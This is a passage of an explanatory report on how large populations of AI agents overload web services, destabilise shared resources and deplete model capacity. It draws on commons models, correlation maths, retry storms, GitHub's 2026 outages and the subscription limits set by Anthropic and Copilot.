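# How populations of AI agents overload infrastructure, destabilise markets and deplete shared resources

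## How many harmless actions add up to a failure

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans a task, acts through tools such as a web browser or a command line, observes the result and repeats these steps. Many agents usually send requests to the same web service, trade in the same market or draw on the same pool of computing power at once. Such a group is a population, even when its members work for different people and exchange no messages. They affect one another through that service, market or resource, which is called their shared environment. A large population can damage its shared environment even if each agent does only what its user asked.

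There is no agreed definition of "agent". *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used products, does not propose one but sets four criteria for inclusion. A product had to work with little supervision, pursue a high-level goal by making at least three tool calls on its own, change something outside the chat window, and handle instructions that leave details open. Ordinary web crawlers would not meet these criteria, and neither would the trading programs of the 2010 flash crash, a collapse of US share prices that lasted minutes, so the behaviour of such programs is evidence about agents only by analogy.

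These failures also differ from attacks. An attacker who wants to bring down a website floods it with traffic, and the remedy is to find the source and block it. Blocking helps less when the traffic comes from ten thousand people's assistants, each sending one ordinary request. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives the example of an assistant that could book a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. Restaurants would hardly notice one person doing this, but if a tenth of the town did it, nobody else could get a table and many tables would stand empty that evening. Economists call this an externality, because the harm falls on people other than the one who decides to act.

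### Overload, swings and depletion

Overload, the simplest kind of failure, happens when demand exceeds capacity. If a server that can answer 150 requests a second receives 300, the queue grows and answers come late or never. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "competitive resource overreach" only for cases where some feasible division of the resource would have let the agents finish their work. If no such division exists, the problem is a shortage, which better-behaved agents would not fix.

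Even with ample capacity, an environment can also swing between overload and idleness when agents' actions are correlated, meaning that they do the same thing at the same time because they share a signal, a model or a schedule. Suppose 100 agents share two servers that can each handle 60, so there is room for everyone. If all the agents read one status page that shows server A busy and server B idle, all 100 move to B, which fails under the load while A stands empty. The page now shows the reverse, and all 100 move back. This is a feedback loop, in which the effect of each move becomes the signal for the next. Agents can also waste capacity without causing a crash. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents had no common objective and no target for how to split up, and they left capacity unused even though they received only correct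 evidence about their environment.

Depletion is slower. Here the resource renews itself, as a fish stock does, and use runs ahead of regrowth. An operator can restart a server once the crowd has gone, but a lake without fish does not restart. The resources most at risk are common-pool resources, which are hard to fence off and which each user's consumption reduces for the others. Vahmian and Paarporn (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games*, start from a standard model of one. Let n be the level of the resource, from 0 (gone) to 1 (full), and x the share of users who consume little. Light users let the resource recover at a rate θ, heavy users draw it down at a rate α, and the level changes over time as

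dn/dt = n(1 − n)[θx − α(1 − x)]

The resource grows while θx exceeds α(1 − x) and shrinks otherwise. The factor n slows recovery as the stock nears zero. Users gradually switch to whichever habit has the higher payoff at the current resource level. Depending on the payoffs, the resource settles at a steady level, swings indefinitely between plenty and scarcity, or collapses. The same situation can therefore produce swings or depletion, and a real incident may well combine these types of failure.

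Hammond and colleagues sort the field differently, by what the agents want. Their three failure modes are miscoordination (agents with the same goal fail to work together), conflict (agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for some and worse for none) and collusion (agents cooperate where they should compete, as when sellers raise prices together). Seven risk factors can lead to these failures. "Destabilising dynamics" is one of the seven, so Hammond and colleagues treat it as a cause of failure and not as a failure in itself. Under it they list:

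- feedback loops and cycles;
- chaos, meaning extreme sensitivity to starting conditions;
- phase transitions, in which a small change tips the whole system into different behaviour;
- distributional shift, in which other agents' behaviour creates situations unlike those in an agent's training.

The survey that the Cooperative AI Foundation announced in February 2025 classes the depletion of shared resources as conflict, and reliance on a few similar models under a separate risk factor, network effects. That suits a survey of causes, but an operator whose service has just gone down cares more about what happened to the service than about whether the agents' goals matched. Much of the survey was also anticipation. In its announcement, *New Report*, the foundation acknowledged that most of these dynamics "have not yet emerged".

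### The pasture

*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) gives the best-known explanation of depletion, using the example of a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from its sale, a gain which Hardin puts at nearly +1. The animal also worsens the overgrazing, but all the herders share that loss, so its owner bears only a fraction of −1.

Suppose ten herders share the pasture, and each extra animal brings its owner a gain of 1 but causes a loss of 2 in grazing, which the ten share equally. A herder who adds an animal gains 1 and loses 0.2, and so ends up 0.8 better off. If all ten add one, each gains 1 but loses ten times 0.2, which leaves everyone 1 worse off than before. Each herder would still gain 0.8 by adding another animal, so nobody has a reason to stop.

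William Forster Lloyd, a political economist at Oxford, made this argument before Hardin, using it in the 1830s to explain why cattle on common land were so puny. Econlib, an online economics library, describes the gain as privatised and the loss as "commonized".

Hardin's argument rests on incentives that arise only when anyone may use the pasture and each user bears only a small part of the damage. It doesn't require users to be malicious or stupid. A sole owner would bear the full damage of 2 for every extra animal and would stop adding them. Each of Hardin's remedies targets one of these two conditions. He discusses private property, taxes and parking meters, and sums up his programme as "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later replied that many communities sustain a commons under rules they make themselves.

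Collapse is also less certain in the mathematical models than in Hardin's account. Vahmian and Paarporn extend their model to one population that restrains itself when the resource runs low and any number of others that never do. The resource collapses if the others together extract it faster than the restrained population can restore it. But for some payoffs, it survives at a lower level even as the number of unrestrained populations grows large. That result assumes that those who set the extraction rates know how much everyone else is taking, and separately run AI agents will seldom have that information.

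Hardin also described pollution as the reverse case, in which people put something into the commons instead of taking something out. A flood of automated messages to a volunteer's inbox is more like pollution than like overgrazing a pasture. Hardin thought pollution was the harder problem to solve, because nobody can readily fence the air or the water.

### Why correlation matters more than numbers

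An operator who plans capacity needs to know how far demand strays above its average. Suppose N agents share a service and each is active in any given second with probability p. Count an active agent as 1 and an idle one as 0. The average total is then Np, and each agent by itself contributes a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of p(1 − p). If the agents act independently, the variance of the total is just the sum of these. If two agents tend to be active in the same seconds, that pair adds something more. Let r be the correlation between them, 0 when one agent's activity gives no information about the other's and 1 when they always act together. The extra term is r p(1 − p), and it occurs once for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs, so

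variance of the total = N p(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

With 10,000 agents and p = 0.01, the mean is 100 requests a second. If r = 0, the variance is 99 and the standard deviation is about 10. A capacity of 150 is then five standard deviations above the mean, and demand exceeds it in about one second in a million, or one second every week and a half. Raising r to 0.01, a correlation far too weak to notice by watching two agents, multiplies the variance by 1 + 9,999 × 0.01, or about 101. The standard deviation rises tenfold to about 100, so the same capacity is only half a standard deviation above the mean.

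How often demand exceeds 150 then depends on where the correlation comes from. The agents' shared level of activity may drift from second to second because they all respond to the same news. Under the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model of such drift, demand exceeds capacity in roughly 22 per cent of seconds. Alternatively, the agents may be independent except for one rare trigger that sets all of them off. With the same mean and the same r, overload then happens in only about one second in 10,000, but each time 10,000 requests arrive at once. An operator who knows only the mean and the correlation cannot tell which of these patterns to expect.

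Growth in the number of agents does much less harm on its own, provided that capacity grows in proportion. If the independent population grows 100-fold, the mean rises to 10,000 but the standard deviation rises only to about 100, so it falls from 10 per cent of the mean to 1 per cent. A large independent population therefore needs less spare capacity per agent than a small one. With r = 0.01 this advantage disappears, because the standard deviation stays about as large as the mean however many agents join. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of trading agents, also concludes from its own framework that the risk from correlation persists as the population grows.

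### Shared models as a source of correlation

Any software can share a schedule or a signal, but AI agents may also share a model. Nearly all of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined relied on three model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini. Two agents running the same model may still choose differently, because a model's output is partly random. But *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* points out that such agents respond with the same probabilities when they receive the same input. A change in that input can therefore move p for the whole population at once, which is the drift in the example above.

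Dividing N by the bracket in the variance formula, 1 + (N − 1)r, gives the number of independent agents to which the group is equivalent. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of agents on the same model, which makes ten of them equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten such agents answered 67.6 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 70.2 per cent for a single agent. The difference is within the margin of error, so using ten agents instead of one did not measurably improve accuracy.

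Buying models from several companies protects against shared errors less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both erred, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies. On 568 forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, though some of the answers may have leaked into the training data. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* also finds that high capability predicts correlated failure but, unlike Kim and colleagues, finds that a shared provider does not.

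These correlations between wrong answers do not measure whether agents reach the same server in the same second, so 0.68 should not be used in the capacity example. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) comes closer to measuring this, because it compares how models and people choose. When there was nothing to gain from agreeing or disagreeing, language models chose far more alike than people did. The models did better than people when the aim was to match, but much worse when the aim was to choose differently, which is what agents need to do to spread out over servers or charging points.

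One experiment seems to point the other way. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents running on small language models repeatedly decide whether to claim a unit of a scarce resource. When capacity was below about half the number of agents, diverse agents that learned from experience overloaded the resource more often than a baseline of identical agents. When capacity was above that level, the diverse agents did better. Johnson concludes that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should run identical cheap software.

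Each agent in the baseline, however, tossed a coin that came up "claim" with a probability equal to capacity divided by population, rather than forecasting demand from past rounds. The agents' choices were therefore independent, and the probability was already set to match average demand to capacity. The worst performer under scarcity was a population of identical agents that learned, which could herd in a block of seven. A block's contribution to the variation in demand grows with the square of its size, so seven agents moving together contribute 7² = 49, while separate groups of three, three and one contribute 9 + 9 + 1 = 19. On this reading, the experiment shows the danger of correlated choices and gives little support for running every agent on the same model.

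### What may set agents apart from human users

People crowd websites and sell in panics too. AI agents might still be a different problem, for reasons that are so far hypotheses:

- They are fast. An agent that makes in a minute the requests a person makes in an hour has a higher p, and a feedback loop can go round several times before anyone reacts. Hammond and colleagues expect more instability wherever agents outpace the people who oversee them.
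- Copies are cheap. A developer who ran one agent yesterday can run fifty today, so N can jump without a single new user.
- Few models stand behind them, which may raise r. The evidence on answers is good and the evidence on timing is thin.
- They persist. A person who meets an error page goes to lunch. An agent may try again at once, and keep trying through the night, so that demand fails to drop when a service slows down.
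- Their instructions omit the shared resource. Hardin's herder at least feels his own 0.2. An agent told to fix a bug or find a cheap flight usually has no instruction at all about the servers it passes through on the way.

Some of these could have the opposite effect. Software can obey a rate limit (a cap on how many requests one user may make in a given time) exactly, and it can delay work until off-peak hours. Every failure also has more ordinary possible explanations, such as a bug, free access or an operator who bought too little capacity. A breakdown supports the hypotheses only if the service would have kept running with the same number of human users who had the same needs.

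## GitHub's outages of 2026 and the load from coding agents

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is a website where programmers store code and work on it together. It has 225 million users, according to ITPro's *The GitHub outage explained* (2026). A programmer records a change as a commit, uploads commits in a push, and opens a pull request to propose that a project adopt them. GitHub Actions, the site's automation service, tests the new code while reviewers comment on the pull request. The reviewers then merge or reject it. Coding agents use the same interfaces as people, so they compete with people and with one another for the same servers and databases.

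*An update on GitHub availability* (GitHub, 2026) lists twelve systems that a single pull request can touch, including code storage, search, notifications, permissions, background jobs, caches and databases. If one of these slows down, several features can slow down with it. *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* (Kumari, 2026) reports GitHub's estimate that each push can lead to thousands of further reads by automated testing and code-scanning systems. An agent that pushes after every small fix can therefore put far more load on GitHub than the size of its code would suggest.

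### What grew, and by how much

In October 2025 GitHub began carrying out a plan to increase its capacity tenfold. By February 2026 it had decided to design for thirty times its current scale. Vlad Fedorov, its chief technology officer, explained in the April update that software development with agents had accelerated sharply since the second half of December 2025. His later post, *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026), reported 2.9 billion commits a month, up from 1.4 billion in April. Merged pull requests grew more slowly over the same months, from a peak of 90 million a month to about 130 million.

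The figures for September are higher still, but they are hard to compare with the earlier ones. Kumari gives 7.38 billion commits for that month, and Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* (2026) presents 1.4, 2.9 and 7.4 billion as one exponential series. These figures almost certainly don't come from the same count. @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), a Japanese account of GitHub's annual Octoverse survey, gives 34.3 billion commits for the twelve months to the end of September. Even if every month from October to April had reached 1.4 billion and every month from May to August 2.9 billion, adding September's 7.4 billion would bring the total to only 28.8 billion.

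The baseline is just as doubtful. In April Willison (2026) quoted Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer, who counted 1 billion commits in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by then, which would be a fourteenfold rise in the annual rate. But Under30CEO's *Agentic Coding Boom* (2026), in a table of Octoverse figures, gives 12.9 billion commits for 2025, which would make the rise to 34.3 billion less than threefold. Merged pull requests rose about 2.4 times, from 538 million to 1.3 billion. The safer estimate is that activity grew two to three times in a year, which is still a large increase for a site of GitHub's size.

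According to GitHub figures reported by @IT, agents started 17 per cent of pull requests in March 2026 and over 40 per cent in September. They started 110 million that month, about six times as many as in March. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026), an outside tracker, found signs of an agent in 32.5 per cent of the public pull requests it had sampled through 27 September. The two shares may differ because Amplifying does not cover private projects, or because it and GitHub identify agents differently.

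GitHub's percentages also imply that pull requests without a detected agent grew from roughly 90 million in March to as many as 165 million in September. By these figures, agents account for a little over half of the increase. Their true share is probably higher, because some agents leave no recognisable mark and people who get help from an agent may open the pull request themselves.

### 17 August, step by step

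The largest of the year's well-documented failures began at 13:28 UTC on Monday 17 August, when traffic to GitHub's data centre in the central United States reached a new peak. GitHub (2026) published a root cause analysis the same evening. GitHub runs sidecars, helper programs that handle network connections, alongside its services. One sidecar reached its limit on simultaneous requests. An automatic rule should have added capacity, but it was configured to measure the load on the service instead of the sidecar, so it added none.

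Requests backed up, and the failure spread until four load balancers, the machines that distribute incoming traffic, could accept no more connections. User authentication went through the same machines, so services that were otherwise working began to reject or delay users. At the worst point, about 20 per cent of requests to the website and API failed, as did about half of all downloads of archives and raw files. GitHub's own software added to the load by retrying failed requests.

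Engineers moved some of the traffic to a data centre in Northern Virginia. When they paused the balancing software on all four saturated machines at once, most services recovered, and by 16:36 the central data centre was back in service.

Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, took longer to recover. Before it can answer, Copilot needs a token, a temporary digital pass issued by a separate service. Late replies from one internal address triggered a bug in Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, that made it repeatedly retry failed token requests. Traffic to the token service, normally 7,000 to 9,000 requests a second, rose to between 70,000 and 100,000. Copilot kept working in GitHub's command-line tool and desktop app, which is consistent with a fault in the editor. GitHub reduced retries from its own gateway and had its load balancers answer token requests with the code 403, "forbidden",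 which did not trigger the retry loop. It then let traffic back in gradually, site by site, and the token service recovered fully at 21:02, almost four and a half hours after most of the rest of GitHub.

GitHub's root cause analysis lists this outage as 7 hours 47 minutes long, counted from the first errors at 13:28. Its availability report for August (GitHub, 2026) lists it as 7 hours 35 minutes, counted from the first public notice at 13:40.

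A more awkward difference concerns the cause of the outage. Fedorov wrote that no code or configuration change had caused it, while the root cause analysis names a misconfigured rule for adding capacity. Both can be true, because the rule may have been wrong for months before a traffic peak exposed it. But someone who read only Fedorov's post would think GitHub had simply had too few machines.

Surfing Complexity's *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* (2026), a reliability engineer's commentary, distinguishes the gateway's retries from the editor's and treats both as safeguards that backfired. Retries usually improve reliability because most failures are brief and the next attempt succeeds. On 17 August, however, they added traffic to machines that were already overloaded. GitHub could not fix the editor during the outage because the faulty code was running on users' computers.

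### How retries multiply load

The extra load from retries follows from a short calculation. Suppose each attempt fails with probability p, independently of the others, and the client (the program that sends the request) retries at most k times. The first attempt always takes place. The second takes place only if the first failed, which has probability p, the third only if both failed, which has probability p², and so on up to pᵏ for the last retry. Adding these up gives

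expected attempts = 1 + p + p² + … + pᵏ = (1 − pᵏ⁺¹)/(1 − p)

With p = 0.5 and three retries, a request leads to 1.875 attempts on average. If every attempt fails, it leads to 4. So retries add the most load when the service is least able to handle it. In practice p isn't fixed, because the added load makes more attempts fail, which triggers more retries. This feedback loop causes a retry storm, the extra load created when clients repeat failed requests faster than the service can recover.

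Retries multiply when a request passes through several layers. An editor may call a gateway, which calls a service, which calls a database. If the database is down and each of the three callers makes 4 attempts (the initial request and three retries), a single click sends 4 requests to the gateway, 16 to the service and 64 to the database. Three retries may have seemed modest to each team, and perhaps none of them knew what the others had chosen.

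The rise on 17 August was between eightfold and fourteenfold, but a single layer with three retries can produce at most a fourfold rise. A client would need nine retries to reach ten attempts. Two layers that each make three or four attempts could also produce a rise of this size, because their attempts multiply to between nine and sixteen. GitHub had to restrain both its gateway and the editor, so this may be what happened. But GitHub also describes a loop in which one failed token operation could generate many extra requests, so the editor may have had no effective limit on its requests.

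### Why an overload can outlast its cause

GitHub had repaired the original fault by 16:36, but the token service stayed overloaded until engineers restricted its traffic. Systems researchers call an overload a metastable failure when it continues after its trigger has gone because it creates enough work to sustain itself.

Suppose a server can answer 150 requests a second and receives 100 new ones. Its clients stop waiting after ten seconds and retry up to three times. A brief spike leaves 2,000 requests in the queue, which the server needs about 13 seconds to work through. By the time it answers a request, the client has stopped waiting and sent another. The server is running at full speed, but every attempt times out, so the 100 new requests a second turn into 400 attempts and the queue cannot shrink.

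After the spike, demand returns to 100 requests a second, which the server handled comfortably a minute earlier. But the server stays down until new requests fall below 37.5 a second, because only then do four attempts per request total less than its capacity of 150. A server with capacity C and at most k retries per request is vulnerable to this kind of failure whenever new demand exceeds C/(k + 1). An operator who sees such a server two-thirds busy may have no obvious reason to worry.

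This explains how GitHub restored a service on 17 August by refusing requests. It refused them with a code that did not trigger retries, which let the queue drain, and it readmitted traffic site by site, which kept the load under the threshold. It is harder to say whether the token service was metastable in the strict sense, because GitHub does not use the word and says that scraping attacks on its download servers also slowed recovery.

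Another way to protect a server is to discard requests whose senders have stopped waiting. In the example, all 150 answers a second would then go to senders who are still waiting. That is more than the 100 new requests arriving each second, so the backlog would clear without anyone's help. GitHub reports that overload protection for its code storage allowed it to serve 6.4 per cent more traffic while cutting the longest delay by 78 per cent.

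### Backoff, random delay and retry budgets

The usual first measure on the client's side is backoff, in which the client waits longer before each retry, for example one second, then two, then four. This gives a short fault time to pass, but it helps less in a long overload. If 100 new requests arrive every second and each leads to three retries, backoff delays the retries, but the server still receives an average of 400 attempts per second. Backoff is more effective when a client sends nothing new until its previous request has finished, as is often the case for an agent working on a single task.

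Backoff can also keep clients synchronized. If 10,000 clients lose their connection in the same second and all wait one second, they retry together, fail, and retry together two seconds later. If a random delay spreads their retries over 100 seconds, they send about 100 requests a second, which the server in the example can handle. In the variance formula, randomness reduces r, the correlation between agents, without changing N, the number of agents.

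A retry budget limits a client's total retries, for example to 10 per cent of its ordinary requests. The client can retry every failure when few requests fail, but when all of them fail, the budget soon runs out and the 100 new requests become 110 attempts, well under 150. Three layers with such budgets multiply the load by 1.1³, or about 1.33, compared with 64 for three layers that each make four attempts. However, some requests fail that would have succeeded with another attempt.

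After the August outages, GitHub began to apply retry limits, retry budgets and varied timeouts to traffic between its own services. It can't impose these on other developers' agents. Microsoft owns both GitHub and Visual Studio Code, so the two can agree on a fix, but for most other clients GitHub has to rely on controls on its side, such as rate limiting and refusing requests.

A client with sound backoff rules may still fail to slow down if it doesn't recognise the response code it receives. GitHub (2026) described such a case in its availability report for May. While adding virtual machines for Actions, GitHub hit one of its own internal rate limits. The software had backoff logic, but the response code did not trigger it. About 8,500 requests for code reviews timed out. An outside developer whose agent handles one error code correctly but overlooks another could cause the same problem.

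### Running without headroom

Better retry rules would probably have shortened the outage that began on 6 August, but would not have prevented it. That day GitHub deployed a routine update to a service that turns events, such as pushes, into jobs for Actions. Replacing the running copies of the service briefly reduced capacity at one site, and the traffic that moved to the other sites pushed them over their limits. The update itself was fine, and engineers rolled it back to make sure.

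If three sites each run at 60 per cent of capacity and one drops out, the other two must each run at 90 per cent to carry its load. If all three run at 80 per cent, the remaining two would each need to run at 120 per cent, overloading them. GitHub lost only part of one site, so it must have had less spare capacity than in this example.

The failure then spread to caches and other internal systems. During recovery, an old bug caused another loop. Runners (the machines that carry out the jobs) received jobs that GitHub had already revoked and got stuck retrying them while valid jobs piled up. The incident lasted 10 hours and 42 minutes.

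On 26 August, a burst of events arrived during the daily peak, when a database was already near its limit. Queries slowed, the database saturated, and Actions runs started much later than normal or failed to start. Switching to a standby copy only partly helped. GitHub had no circuit breaker, an automatic rule that holds back incoming work at the first signs of strain, so engineers had to set limits by hand. Their first limits were slightly too high to protect the database, and they later raised the limits slowly. The incident lasted 2 hours and 50 minutes. GitHub is now adding an automatic breaker. It also plans to limit how often its software falls back to the main database when a copy lags behind, because these fallbacks, like retries, can add load to a system under strain.

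GitHub said in its summary of 26 August that its shared infrastructure had not kept up with the growth of Actions. By the time of Fedorov's August post, it had added more than 3 million processor cores and moved roughly 58 per cent of its platform load to Microsoft's Azure cloud, up from 12 per cent in May. But demand uses up such gains quickly. In August GitHub moved a third of the jobs on one strained Actions cluster to spare machines, which lowered peak processor use in its cache from 98 to 80 per cent. It expected the added headroom to last three months.

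### How much the agents explain

Agents plausibly drove most of GitHub's growth. GitHub says they did, the timing fits the arrival of better coding agents, and the agents' share of pull requests more than doubled in six months. GitHub sells agents and has an interest in describing them as a success, but Amplifying found a share of the same order of magnitude in an independent sample.

The evidence that this growth caused the outages is weaker. None of GitHub's accounts of 17 August separates agents' traffic from people's at the peak. The data centre's rule for adding capacity was set up wrongly, so the data centre would presumably have failed at the same peak if human programmers had caused it. The retries came from a bug in an ordinary editor's code for fetching a pass, not from a language model deciding to try again. Fedorov wrote that the growth explained the pressure on GitHub but "does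 not excuse these outages". At most, the evidence supports the claim that agents made the peak arrive sooner, before GitHub was ready for it.

GitHub also had a retry storm months before the acceleration that Fedorov describes. On 12 August 2025, the connection between its load balancers and search servers became unreliable. GitHub (2025) reported that retries hid the problem at first, but queues of retries then overwhelmed the load balancers. Up to 75 per cent of searches failed.

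Many incidents in 2026 were unrelated to growth. On 23 April a software fault merged 2,092 pull requests incorrectly. Four days later a search system became overloaded, and GitHub thought the likely cause was a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Of the five incidents in August, one followed an outage at a database provider and another followed a failure at the company that serves the Kimi K3 model.

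The number of incidents did not rise with the number of commits. GitHub reported six incidents in February, four in March, ten in April and nine in May. It then reported six in June, eight in July and five in August, while commits roughly doubled. This is only weak evidence against the view that agents contributed to the outages, because GitHub was adding capacity throughout and a ten-hour outage counts the same as a short one.

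Orosz (2026), who writes a newsletter for software engineers, asked in the spring why the load from AI was breaking GitHub and not other vendors, in a month when a third-party tracker had put GitHub's availability at 86 per cent. One reason may be that GitHub received more of the load. But its list of repairs suggests that its design also contributed. In 2026 it was still moving heavily used code out of one large program and separating critical services that depended on one another. In August it moved the core authentication tables off its oldest shared database, which removed about a million queries a second from that database's copies. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka tsunamisi GitHub’ı vurdu* (2026) reports that GitHub attributed its outages partly to the move to Azure.

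The same caution applies to other outages of the period. Officials and experts traced the US outages of November 2026 mostly to maintenance and software errors.

GitHub's incidents bear on two ways in which agents might differ from human users, one of which is that their actions may be correlated. GitHub's accounts give no indication that agents acted in unison on 17 August, and steady growth past a fixed limit is enough to explain the peak. But the tenfold surge at the token service was correlated, because copies of one editor with the same bug responded to the same delay. Popular agent software could cause a similar surge, whichever model it runs on.

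The other is persistence, for which the evidence is mixed. Amplifying finds that agents open only 2.1 per cent fewer pull requests at weekends than on weekdays. But GitHub's chart of Actions runs, which combines people and agents, still shows a dip every week. All three of August's capacity failures began on weekdays between about 9:30 and 11:30 a.m. New York time. Three cases prove little, especially as one followed a deployment, which engineers tend to schedule for working hours. Still, people's working hours seem to determine when GitHub is busiest, even if agents then do much of the work.

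## AI subscriptions and the shortage of model capacity

Coding agents put load on the machines that run their language models, as well as on GitHub. Each step an agent takes sends another request to a model, which runs on expensive chips in a data centre. A subscriber can start another agent in seconds, at no extra cost if the subscription is a flat monthly fee, but the provider needs months to add chips.

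### What a flat fee does to demand

Suppose a provider has 1,000 subscribers and enough capacity for 10,000 tasks a day. At first the subscribers all work by hand and send about 5 tasks a day each, so demand is 5,000 and half the capacity is spare. Then 5 per cent of them, or 50 people, set up agents that send 200 tasks a day each. The other 950 still send 4,750, and the agents send 10,000. Demand is now 14,750, almost 50 per cent more than the provider can handle, although the number of subscribers is the same.

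Far fewer agents would have been enough to use up the spare capacity. Each subscriber who switches to an agent adds 195 tasks a day, so the capacity runs out when the 26th switches. A provider that forecasts demand from its subscriber count would get no warning, because switching doesn't change the count.

If the provider turns away the excess at random, about a third of requests fail. Someone working by hand gets 3.4 tasks done instead of 5, while the owner of an agent gets about 136 done. An owner who switched off one agent would free capacity for everyone else but gain nothing, which is the incentive behind the tragedy of the commons.

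Unlike Hardin's pasture, model capacity has an owner who can restrict access. It is a common-pool resource only because the provider chose to sell access without charging for each use. The harm also depends on the time of day, since an agent that runs at 3 a.m. on otherwise idle chips may not delay anyone.

Serving a request costs the provider money even when chips are idle. A subscription can therefore fail either because chips run out at busy hours or because the heaviest users cost more to serve than they pay.

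### Anthropic's limits

On 28 July 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced weekly limits for its Pro and Max plans (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). It said that some subscribers were running Claude Code, its coding agent, around the clock, and that one had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage" on a $200 plan. If that means dollars in a single month, it was at least 100 times the fee. In an email quoted by VentureBeat, Anthropic said that constant background use was affecting capacity for everyone. It expected the limits to affect less than 5 per cent of subscribers.

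The limits began on 28 August, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic is putting a limit on a Claude AI feature* (2025). Most subscribers on the top plan could expect 240 to 480 hours a week with Sonnet 4, the cheaper of two models. A week has only 168 hours, so only subscribers who ran several sessions at once were likely to reach that limit. Most could expect 24 to 40 hours a week with the more expensive Opus 4, which a single session running non-stop would use up within two days.

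A weekly limit doesn't stop everyone from working at the same hour. In March 2026 Anthropic tightened its session limits at peak times and left its weekly limits unchanged. An Anthropic employee quoted in The Letter Two's *Anthropic’s Demand Problem Is a Good Problem* (2026) said that about 7 per cent of users would hit session limits they would not have hit before, and advised them to move heavy background jobs to off-peak hours. Days earlier, Anthropic had offered double limits outside the window from 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays. That window includes the New York morning, when GitHub's August capacity failures began.

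On 4 April Anthropic went further and stopped covering third-party harnesses, other developers' programs for running a model as an agent. TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026) reports that subscribers who used one, such as the open-source OpenClaw, had to pay for that use separately and received a one-off credit worth a month's fee. The Next Web (2026) put the increase at up to fifty times users' previous costs. Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw* reports that its writer, a self-described demanding user, faced charges of $25 to $50 a day, or $750 to $1,500 a month. Anthropic's top plan cost $200 a month at the time of the 2025 limits.

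Anthropic's email to subscribers cited capacity constraints and gave priority to its core products, according to the Forrester account. But the April rule restricted a kind of software instead of an amount of use, and it favoured Anthropic's own agent, Claude Code, which needs chips just as OpenClaw does when left running overnight. Capacity is a plausible reason for the rule, since people install software like OpenClaw to leave it working unattended, but it may not be the only one.

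Anthropic has since changed its policy. It planned to give subscribers a separate monthly credit from 15 June for third-party agents and its own Agent SDK, a kit for building agents. Zed, a code editor company, listed the credits as $20 to $200, depending on the plan. On 15 June Anthropic paused this change, and its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) says that third-party apps still draw on ordinary subscription limits. But Anthropic's developer documentation forbids outside developers from routing requests through their users' plans, which leaves the position of OpenClaw's users unclear.

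Anthropic raised its usage limits when it got more chips, which is the best evidence that it had been short of chips and not only of money. On 6 May it announced a deal for all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with over 220,000 graphics processors. The same day, according to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, it doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits on its paid plans and dropped the peak-hour reduction for Pro and Max. A week later it raised weekly limits by half, in a promotion that ran until 19 July. More chips would not have made heavy users more profitable, so lost money alone would not explain the change, although Anthropic may also have wanted to win subscribers from its rivals.

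It is less clear that agents caused the shortage. In April, Anthropic (2026) attributed poor reliability at peak hours to "unprecedented consumer growth" and did not single out agents. Its annualised revenue had more than tripled since the end of 2025. A company growing that fast could run short of chips even if none of its customers used agents.

### Copilot's closed door

GitHub's Copilot plans included a monthly allowance of premium requests, and the charge for a request did not depend on how long the agent worked on it. GitHub (2026) acknowledged that a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost the subscriber the same. The cheapest way to use such a plan is to pack as much work as possible into each request, which agents are good at.

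On 20 April 2026 GitHub paused new sign-ups for its Pro, Pro+ and Student plans, tightened usage limits and removed Anthropic's Opus models from Pro. Joe Binder, GitHub's vice president of product, wrote that a handful of requests now commonly cost more than the plan price (quoted in TechBriefly, 2026), which was $10 a month for Pro. This points more clearly to a shortage of money than of model capacity, but GitHub also warned that service would get worse for everyone if it did nothing.

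GitHub uses session limits to protect the service at peak times. It introduced weekly limits, which cap the total number of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), to control the cost of long, parallel agent sessions.

A pause on sign-ups gives a provider time to add capacity but does little to limit demand from existing subscribers. In the invented example, another 50 existing subscribers switching to agents would add 9,750 tasks a day, the same number that 1,950 new subscribers working by hand would add.

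GitHub's longer-term answer was to charge by use. Since 1 June, Copilot has deducted credits for each token at published rates. A Pro plan still costs $10 and includes $10 of credits. Subscribers who run out must buy more or stop, because GitHub no longer lets them switch to a cheaper model. People on annual plans kept the old system until their plans expired, but with higher charges for each model.

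GitHub's *Copilot individual plan sign-ups are reopening* (2026) announced on 17 June that sign-ups would gradually reopen to new subscribers. The timing is consistent with a fall in demand but doesn't prove one, because a provider has less reason to turn customers away once heavy users pay for what they consume, even if their usage stays the same.

### Counting bad days

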